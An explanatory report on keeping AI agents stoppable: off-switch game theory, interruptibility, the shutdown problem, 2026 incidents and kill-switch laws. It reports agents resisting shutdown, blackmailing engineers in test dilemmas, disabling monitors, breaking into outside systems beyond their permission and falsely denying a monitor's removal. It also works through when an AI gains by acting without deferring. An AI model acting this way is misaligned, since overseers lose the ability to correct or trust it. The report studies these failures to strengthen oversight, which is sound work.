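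The company can audit the AI by having people read a random sample of the actions it cleared. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 errors among 10,000 cleared actions. At 38.6 seconds per action, reading the sample takes more than three hours, and ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about ten times as long.

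## Why a capable system might resist or delay a check

The agents described so far mostly made mistakes without trying to avoid the reviewer. A system that plans ahead may also have a reason to avoid or postpone a check. An ordinary task can give it that reason, even if it has no fear of being switched off and no secret aim.

### An incentive without a survival instinct

Suppose the database agent's only goal is a clean customer table by 6 a.m. If a reviewer halts it at midnight and doesn't let it continue, the table won't be ready, so an agent that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will favour plans in which nobody stops it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version of this argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument applies to almost any goal that an agent can't reach while switched off.

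The incentive to avoid a review grows with the chance that the reviewer will end the work, so it is strongest when the review is most likely to find a problem. If the agent puts that chance at 2%, avoiding the review raises its chance of success by at most two percentage points, and a small risk or drawback outweighs the gain. If the agent has merged thousands of records by phone number and thinks there is a 60% chance that the reviewer will object, it has much more to gain by avoiding the review.

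Some people have replied that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. That is true if the system doesn't look ahead or if its goal properly includes stopping on request, but such a goal has proved difficult to write.

An agent can also do harm by stopping late. If the midnight review starts half an hour late, the database agent makes another 1,000 merges. Definitions of safe behaviour can miss this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) acknowledges that its definition allows an agent to resist for a while, or to influence the decision to stop it, as long as it eventually shuts down. A rule for mandatory checks should therefore include a deadline and count a late stop as a failure.

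Delay is hard to judge because there is often a good reason for it, such as a half-finished change or a question about an unclear instruction. This is another reason to set out in advance, in written closing procedures, when an agent may delay, rather than leave the decision to the agent.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse the incentive with a small game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off. Switching off has a payoff of 0.

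Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A perfect human allows the action when it is good and stops the robot when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

In "The Off-Switch Game," the robot leaves its off switch alone only because the human knows whether its proposed action is good and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who always decides correctly is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

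Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε.

Deferring to the human has a higher expected value than acting without permission, which is worth 2, only if the human's error rate ε is below 0.4. If the human errs half the time, deferring is worth 1, so the robot does better by acting without permission.

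The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10(p − ε). When p is above one half, deferring is better only if the human's error rate, ε, is below the robot's own expected error rate, 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Value of deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time |
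| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A robot that is completely certain what it should do gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a perfect one, and if the human might make a mistake, the robot does better to act on its own judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

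Waiting can also remove the incentive to defer. If waiting reduces the payoff by w, deferring to a perfect human is worth 6 − w, which is better than acting without asking only if w is below 4. If the human errs 20% of the time, w has to be below 2. A company that answers requests quickly therefore gives such a robot more reason to ask. It should also avoid scoring agents on total time if that includes time spent waiting for approval.

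Real reviewers make different kinds of error at different rates. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best display approved 85.8% of harmless requests and 24.2% of harmful ones. With those reviewers, deferring in the original example is worth about 4.2, so the robot would still ask. But once it is more than about 84% sure, it does better by acting. At 97% confidence, it would ask only if the harm from a bad outcome were at least six times the benefit of a good one, which is another reason to reserve gates for serious actions.

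### How far the game applies

The robot may overestimate the chance that an action is good. This overconfidence makes a human check necessary, but it also removes the robot's reason to accept one. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and a blocked one 0, and the human errs 10% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that an action is good, it calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. If the true chance is 30%, acting is actually worth −4 and deferring 2.

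Later versions of the game keep this condition. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, a robot must be uncertain to have any reason to leave its switch working. The 0.4 threshold shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough. The 2025 model covers a single exchange in which both sides know the starting probabilities, whereas a company reviews its agents repeatedly and has to guess what they have inferred about its reviewers.

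A more basic objection is that the robot in the game already aims at what the human wants. Developers train today's agents on text and scored tasks, and nobody has shown that this produces an agent with that aim and a sensible degree of doubt about what the human wants. So the game is better read as a design target than as a description of current models.

Even an agent that met the target would defer only while it considered its reviewers good enough. That judgment is a poor basis for a mandatory check, especially when reviewers are overloaded, which is one reason to keep the limit outside the agent's control.

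### Agents that learn from being stopped

An agent may learn to avoid interruptions without knowing what an off switch is. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to prefer the actions that led to more reward. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for carrying a parcel through a corridor and 8 for taking it around the outside, where nobody stops it. Staff stop it in the corridor half the time, and a stopped trip earns nothing. The corridor then averages 5 points, so the robot learns to go outside.

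In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) look for methods by which an agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the behaviour it eventually learns.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard method, is already safely interruptible and that another, Sarsa, needs only a simple change to become so. Sarsa calculates the value of moving into the corridor from what the robot did next, which half the time was a forced stop, so its estimate falls to 5. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken next, which was to carry on, so its estimate stays at 10. The two researchers also show how to make an idealised learner with unlimited computing power safely interruptible if its environment is deterministic.

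In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky summarises interruptibility as updating the agent after an interruption as though it had received exactly the reward it expected. He treats it as a subproblem of corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting.

A safely interruptible agent learns nothing from being stopped, even when the stop was a response to a bad action. If staff stop the robot because children are playing in the corridor, it will keep trying to use the corridor and staff will have to keep stopping it. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, treats a stop as evidence that its action was bad. Learning nothing from a stop is better when staff are only testing the switch. When the action was bad, the developer has to teach the agent to avoid it some other way, for example by deducting points for entering an occupied corridor.

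The proof also concerns what an agent learns from its own interruptions, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about off switches before anyone interrupts it. It can work out what a stop would do to its task. In a group of learning agents, when staff stop one, the others learn from the resulting change in its behaviour.

Developers can train an agent to avoid oversight if they score halted runs as failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of the runs it finishes, but an approval gate halts a quarter of all runs. If halted runs count as failures, the average success rate is 60%. Training will then favour any way of working that never triggers the gate and succeeds more than 60% of the time, even if it is worse at the task. Developers can remove that pressure by leaving halted runs out of the score or giving them the average score of finished runs.

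### The shutdown problem

Changing how an agent learns doesn't settle what its goal should be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces this question to Nate Soares and colleagues, who asked in 2015 how to build agents that preserve their programmers' ability to correct them or shut them down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later narrowed the question to how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

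A designer can try to remove an agent's incentive to resist a stop button by compensating it for being stopped. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 points to the agent and being stopped is worth 0, which gives it a reason to keep the button from being pressed. If the designer adds 9 points for being stopped, the agent still prefers to finish. If the designer adds 11, the agent prefers to be stopped and has a reason to get someone to press the button. Only adding exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the right amount changes whenever the value the agent expects from continuing changes.

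Even the exact payment, which removes a system's reason to disable its off switch, gives it no reason to keep the switch working. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve in 2015 was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If a database agent's cleanup happened to delete the program that delivers stop orders, the payment would give the agent no reason to avoid or repair the damage.

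Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Perez infers that qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience and fine discrimination between options, can strengthen this incentive.

An agent has more to gain from disabling a stop button if it values work further in the future. Suppose it could remove a 5% chance of being stopped for good by giving up one hour of work. If it counts only the next eight hours of work, it would gain 0.4 hours on average and lose one, so it leaves the button alone. If it counts the next 100 hours, it would gain five hours on average and still lose only one. Developers who train agents to care about results that are days away may therefore be strengthening the incentive to interfere.

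The theorems show that a developer can't assume an otherwise competent and far-sighted agent will accept shutdown. However, they describe agents with orderly preferences, and a real model may be too inconsistent for them to apply, so they don't predict that any particular product will resist.

Perez also describes a proposal that reverses the incentive by making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its secondary one. A weak system can't shut itself down, so it does the work instead. A system strong enough to defeat its containment switches itself off. This protects people only if the developers then stop building stronger systems, which no design can guarantee. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* also points out that an agent that shuts down at the first opportunity is fairly safe but not very useful.

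*Revisiting the shutdown problem* changes Thornley's requirements in ways that suit a company better. It replaces the button with any request to shut down, and it requires the agent to stop only in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it. For example, a database agent that noticed it had been following planted instructions should be free to ask for a halt. The company should specify when the agent must stop, because an agent that could add exceptions would have another way to postpone a stop.

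A system can also obey a shutdown order after its earlier actions have made the order ineffective. *Human Control* (2023) models shutdown as two decisions by the system, one before the human's request and one after it. For example, the system might create sub-agents that don't obey the request, then comply with it while they keep running. Under the model, a system therefore counts as shut down only when its sub-agents have stopped too. A company testing its agents should also examine what they did in the hours before the stop order.

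None of this work amounts to a complete solution. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* still called corrigibility an open problem in 2024.

### What agents did in 2026

In experiments, some models have resisted shutdown to finish a task, but such tests can miss less direct resistance. Under *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a stop would count as fully compliant.

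People need monitoring to know when to stop an agent. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases from October 2026 in which agents at OpenAI weakened it during routine programming work. One agent silenced automatic alerts to the security team because it took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. The other removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them.

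OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. It is developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The seven runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so with a two-hour oversight interval, a reviewer would have checked each run at least four times.

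Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to complete the exercise. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. One internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the incident.

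In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Every agent should have a way to give up and report that it can't finish, and the developer shouldn't score an honest report lower than a reckless attempt.

Anthropic then recreated the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is large, but 30% is far too high for a system that can reach the internet. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so their rate in real systems could be quite different.

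### Which explanation fits

The explanation that best fits these incidents is over-persistence, in which an agent keeps pursuing its task after a sensible employee would stop. Anthropic found this pattern directly, and OpenAI found something similar after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and plenty of time and computing. Action caps and oversight intervals help by limiting how much time and computing an agent can use.

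An agent's motive can be benign even when the result is not. A security team that receives no alerts misses the same problems whether the agent meant to hide something or only wanted to finish a repair. An agent also doesn't need a sinister goal to have an incentive to resist a check, and an over-persistent agent behaves much like the coffee-fetching robot.

Ambiguous instructions explain part of this behaviour. Anthropic's prompts hadn't specified which systems the models could attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But clearer signs that its surroundings were real hardly changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better wording is easy to try and worth trying, but it wouldn't have been enough for Mythos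 5. Ambiguity also wouldn't explain why one of OpenAI's agents denied removing a monitor, although agents often report their work inaccurately even without a motive to deceive.

A model may also resist a check because it is acting out a fictional role. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They think the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In one of their tests, a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is decent evidence for such dilemmas, but the explanation may apply less to routine programming work, which is much less like a story.

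The security exercises are harder to interpret because the models repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. Anthropic first accepted this belief as the reason for their behaviour, but later said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the simulation claim was at least partly a rationalisation.

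Misaligned goals are the explanation with the least direct support in these incidents, but also the hardest to rule out. Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on inspecting what happens inside models, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Part of the reason for that work is that reading models' written reasoning may become less reliable. One of Anthropic's own monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Failing to find a hidden goal is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it might seem.

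A company running agents probably can't determine why an agent resists a check, but it can act without knowing. Clear instructions and an easy way to give up on a task help if the cause is persistence or ambiguity, but they might not help if the agent has a hidden goal. A limit that the agent can't change works in all these cases, and checks at random times are harder for it to plan around.

### Training agents to accept checks

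If a model has learned a bad response to being stopped, more training might teach it a better one. Kutasov and colleagues tried several training methods, mostly on older models, and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

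The best results came from training material quite unlike the test. In it, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or undermining oversight asked the AI for advice. The AI gave a careful answer in line with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's detailed description of its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Training on this advice reduced misbehaviour to about zero with one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas.

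The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When no model rewrote the answers to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of material persisted through further reinforcement learning.

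These results are encouraging because the models applied what they had learned to situations that the training hadn't covered. Training directly on the dilemmas improved the score on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the test became less useful for detecting problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this direct training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

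Anthropic applied the better methods to its production models from Opus 4.5 onwards, but the later Opus 4.7 still attacked a company it recognised as real. Anthropic says its pre-release testing didn't predict the 2026 incidents. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over to some new situations, though nobody can yet reliably predict which ones.

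Faster research won't remove this difficulty by itself. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models and improved their scores on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure, without making the models less capable. Fixes for known failures have evidently become much easier to find, but the benchmarks can confirm that a fix works only in situations like the ones they test.

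Training an agent to avoid harmful actions is still worthwhile, even if a company also enforces limits from outside. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to do something harmful, and the harness independently blocks 95% of its attempts. If the agent tries 80 times, about four attempts get through. If training reduces the number of attempts to 30, about one or two get through.

A low refusal rate on a test shouldn't persuade the company to lengthen the oversight interval. If an agent accepts all 1,000 stop orders in a test, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.3%, even if real stops closely resemble the test. The test may also never have covered an agent that has worked for 20 hours and is about to miss a deadline. The company should keep some of its tests out of the training data, and the tests should include long runs, tasks with no permitted solution, and stop orders that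 arrive just before the agent finishes.

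## What laws and standards require

Most laws, bills and guidelines on overseeing AI require that someone be able to stop a system, but let companies decide how long it may work before anyone checks it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people from images of their faces. It would probably not cover an agent that merges duplicate customer records. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button" (quoted in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' 2026 companion report to the Singapore Consensus). The system must then halt in a safe state.

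The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a watchlist. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

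The only number set in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is two reviewers. Otherwise, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A company could try to defend a check every ten minutes or every ten hours on that basis.

These duties, including Article 14's stop-button requirement, were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

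### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would bind companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering an AI system to others through an online service or by similar means, if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These thresholds would exclude the company with the customer database but probably include its model provider.

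Each company would have to be able to do four things:

- Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing any more output.
- End users' access to the system.
- Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk.
- Shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue rules on this within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or switching its users to an earlier version. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would "establish a graduated response framework". However, the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider such a framework, so the Secretary could decide against it.

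**Emergency orders.** The Secretary could order a company to use any of the four capabilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
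- People lose control of the system, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor, or getting unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so an agent that removed a monitor during routine programming, as one did at OpenAI in October, might qualify even if nothing else went wrong. This would let the government act early, but it also gives the Secretary wide discretion, limited mainly by a requirement that the order be proportionate.

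The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu's office cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but the agents that broke in were being tested at the time. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents got out of that environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in a structured test. Congress should settle this in the text, because otherwise the law may not cover one of the incidents that prompted it.

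**Appeals and deadlines.** A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and a missed deadline counts as a refusal. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

The bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts or set a deadline for the system to stop. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to end a training run after an alert in September, and it's unclear whether such a delay would break the law. A time limit for stopping would make compliance much easier to test.

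Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to switch off its main product. The Secretary could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could go to court.

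The bill's weakest point is testing. It would require companies to maintain their shutdown capability but not to test it, although the Secretary might add tests in the rules. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a defect that nobody at the company noticed could disable the shutdown capability for years without a violation.

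### Two related bills

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more proposals. One is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which members of both parties introduced on 15 September. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop standards, guidelines and best practices for controlling AI agents. NIST's standards are usually voluntary, so the bill's effect would depend on whether customers, insurers or later laws required compliance.

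The AI Emergency Button Act is another kill-switch bill. Its Senate sponsor, Republican John Kennedy, asked for unanimous consent to advance it in September, but the Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so this doesn't show how an ordinary vote would go. Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. None of the three proposals has become law.

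### California changes course

In 2024, California came close to requiring a shutdown capability. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before they started training the largest models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, he objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and insisted that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself". In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency.

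The incidents of 2026 changed Newsom's position. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, reports that the governor revived several ideas from the vetoed bill, including the kill switch. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, gave officials until 16 November to advise whether a kill switch was feasible and likely to work. They also had to consider having an independent organisation verify the switch "on an ongoing basis". The order instructed only state agencies and did not require developers to build anything.

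Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. It could use the shutdown power when a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

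Large developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The shutdown demonstration is a clear improvement on the federal bill, provided the tester is independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. One recommendation is therefore that state officials consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

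These are still proposals. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Even if they act quickly, verification organisations may not be ready, because the September order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria those organisations must meet.

### Should a government be able to order a shutdown?

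The best argument for letting a government order a shutdown is that a developer doesn't bear all the harm its system causes. Suppose a shutdown would cost the developer $50 million and its customers another $50 million. A real fault would cause $1 billion of harm, of which the developer would pay $100 million. Counting everyone's losses, the developer should shut the system down when the chance of a fault reaches 10%, but if it counts only its own, it has a financial reason to wait until 50%. A government could act between those two points.

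A dedicated law would also save governments from having to improvise. Lieu's office complains that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against two Anthropic models, which ended with everyone losing access to them.

Voters seem to favor a shutdown switch. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% supported requiring companies to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. But people who support that requirement may not want a minister or governor to control the switch.

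**Due process.** Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who would use it, but its broad definition of an incident leaves the Secretary much of the decision about when a shutdown is justified. A government could misuse that discretion against a company it disliked, and a wrongly accused company would lose customers while it waited for an appeal.

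Anthropic has proposed that California let courts pause AI models that pose a near-term risk of catastrophic harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to act. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI, which like Anthropic has an obvious interest in the outcome, supports shutdown controls but did not endorse these court orders.

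A court offers better protection against abuse but takes longer. If a judge took six hours to rule, an agent making 20 changes a minute would make another 7,200 in that time. A reasonable compromise would be to let an official order an immediate stop that expires after a set period, such as three days, unless a court extends it. The government would then have to justify keeping the system off.

McEachran advises organisations to prepare for a shutdown because it could disrupt work around the world. Thousands of companies that did nothing wrong may rely on a single model to answer customers, check invoices and reset passwords. Anthropic argues that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and prefers narrower steps such as stopping one agent or cutting off one customer.

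This objection is convincing against a law that allows only a full shutdown, but less so against the Kill Switch Act, which already requires companies to be able to suspend individual accounts. The Act also requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules. Congress could extend that duty to emergency orders.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers, even if a government orders it to. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so governments may soon be unable to shut down systems as capable as those that worry lawmakers today.

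The Kill Switch Act has the Secretary consider how developers release weights when updating the bill's definitions, but a wider definition wouldn't make downloaded copies any easier to stop. For open-weight models, the main decision is whether to publish the weights, so Anthropic's proposal to let a court block a release would be more useful than a kill switch. Blocking a release would have a downside, because researchers and companies benefit from studying and adapting these models.

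**Using existing law.** Governments can also act without shutdown powers. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and computer crime can already steer developers towards agents that allow proper human oversight. California began to test this approach in the week of Newsom's announcement, when its attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents. A lawsuit comes too late to stop an agent, but the threat of damages gives companies a reason to check their agents more often.

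### Guidelines, company codes and weapons

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus has no legal force, but it explains who should build what in more detail than the laws do. Bengio and colleagues want developers to put the override outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent can't interfere with it. The organisation that uses the agent decides when to intervene, and whoever controls the system the agent works in must be able to reverse its effects. This division is practical because the developer usually can't restore a customer's database.

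They recommend matching human oversight, including approvals, monitoring and batch reviews, to each action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Organisations may relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. That makes sense for routine work, where mistakes are common enough to measure. A good record is much weaker evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster, so companies should keep requiring human approval for irreversible actions however well the agent has performed.

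The same report describes guidance from two governments. Singapore's framework for agents recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or limits the user has set. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models requires a model to put human control ahead of finishing its task, accept being shut down, and fail a task if the only alternative is to get round a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). At the time of the article, Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Such a code could make an agent easier to stop, but it can't replace an external limit.

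The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), comes closest to requiring an oversight interval. It binds the department's own organisations and requires an autonomous weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

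For example, an operator might send a weapon to search a ten-kilometre square for enemy radar for 30 minutes. If it has found nothing by then, it can't keep searching or move to another area. The permission expires like a lease, and the limit on area works somewhat like an action cap because it restricts how much the weapon can affect. The directive doesn't specify figures, so a commander could allow five minutes or five hours.

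### Do any of them fix an interval?

| Instrument | Who may order a stop | What decides how often a person checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Its risks, its autonomy and the context |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company |
| California's recommendations | The company, or the state in an emergency | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
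| Singapore Consensus companion report | The human operator | The risk, sensitivity and reversibility of each action |
| Directive 3000.09 | The commander or operator | The time and area they intend for each engagement |

None of the legal texts here sets an oversight interval or action cap for AI agents, and neither the governor's announcement nor the press account of California's recommendations mentions one. The numbers in the legal texts are mostly thresholds for which companies the rules cover, deadlines for reporting incidents and limits on fines. A developer would comply with the Kill Switch Act even if its agent worked for a month without a review, as long as somebody could still switch the agent off.

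Rules in other fields do require limits. UN Regulation 171 fixes how many seconds a driver may look away, while the US market access rule leaves each broker to choose its own limits.

### What a number would gain, and how it would age

A fixed limit on the time between human checks is much easier to enforce than a duty of proportionate oversight. If the law set a two-hour maximum, an inspector could find a violation by reading the timestamps in a log, without proving that the risk was high or that the agent had done harm. A fixed limit would also protect careful companies from competitors that save money by checking less, and would give an engineer a good answer to a manager who wants the agent to keep running.

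Choosing one number for all agents is harder than choosing one for all drivers. Cars on the same road travel at similar speeds, but one agent may draft newsletters while another controls a power station, and a new model can change the speed and error rate of either.

Suppose a law fixed the interval at the best value from the earlier example, one hour or 2,000 merges. A new model then works ten times as fast and makes a tenth as many errors per merge. By the square-root formula, the best interval is now about 19 minutes, or 6,300 merges, so the one-hour limit is about three times too long and the 2,000-merge cap about three times too strict.

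Requiring reviews too often tires reviewers. If the law allows too long an interval between reviews, that interval may become normal practice, since companies tend to treat a legal maximum as the recommended amount. A rule about frequency can't ensure that anyone reads the log, so a regulator should also ask what share of planted errors the reviewers catch.

Thresholds set in dollars can also become outdated. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at prevailing prices. If prices fell by 30% a year, the computing behind a $250 million system would cost about $86 million after three years. Read literally, the bill would then no longer cover that system, even though it was just as capable as before. To account for such changes, the bill has the Secretary update its definitions every year. Congress could handle oversight intervals the same way, by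 requiring a limit in law and having an agency set and revise the figure.

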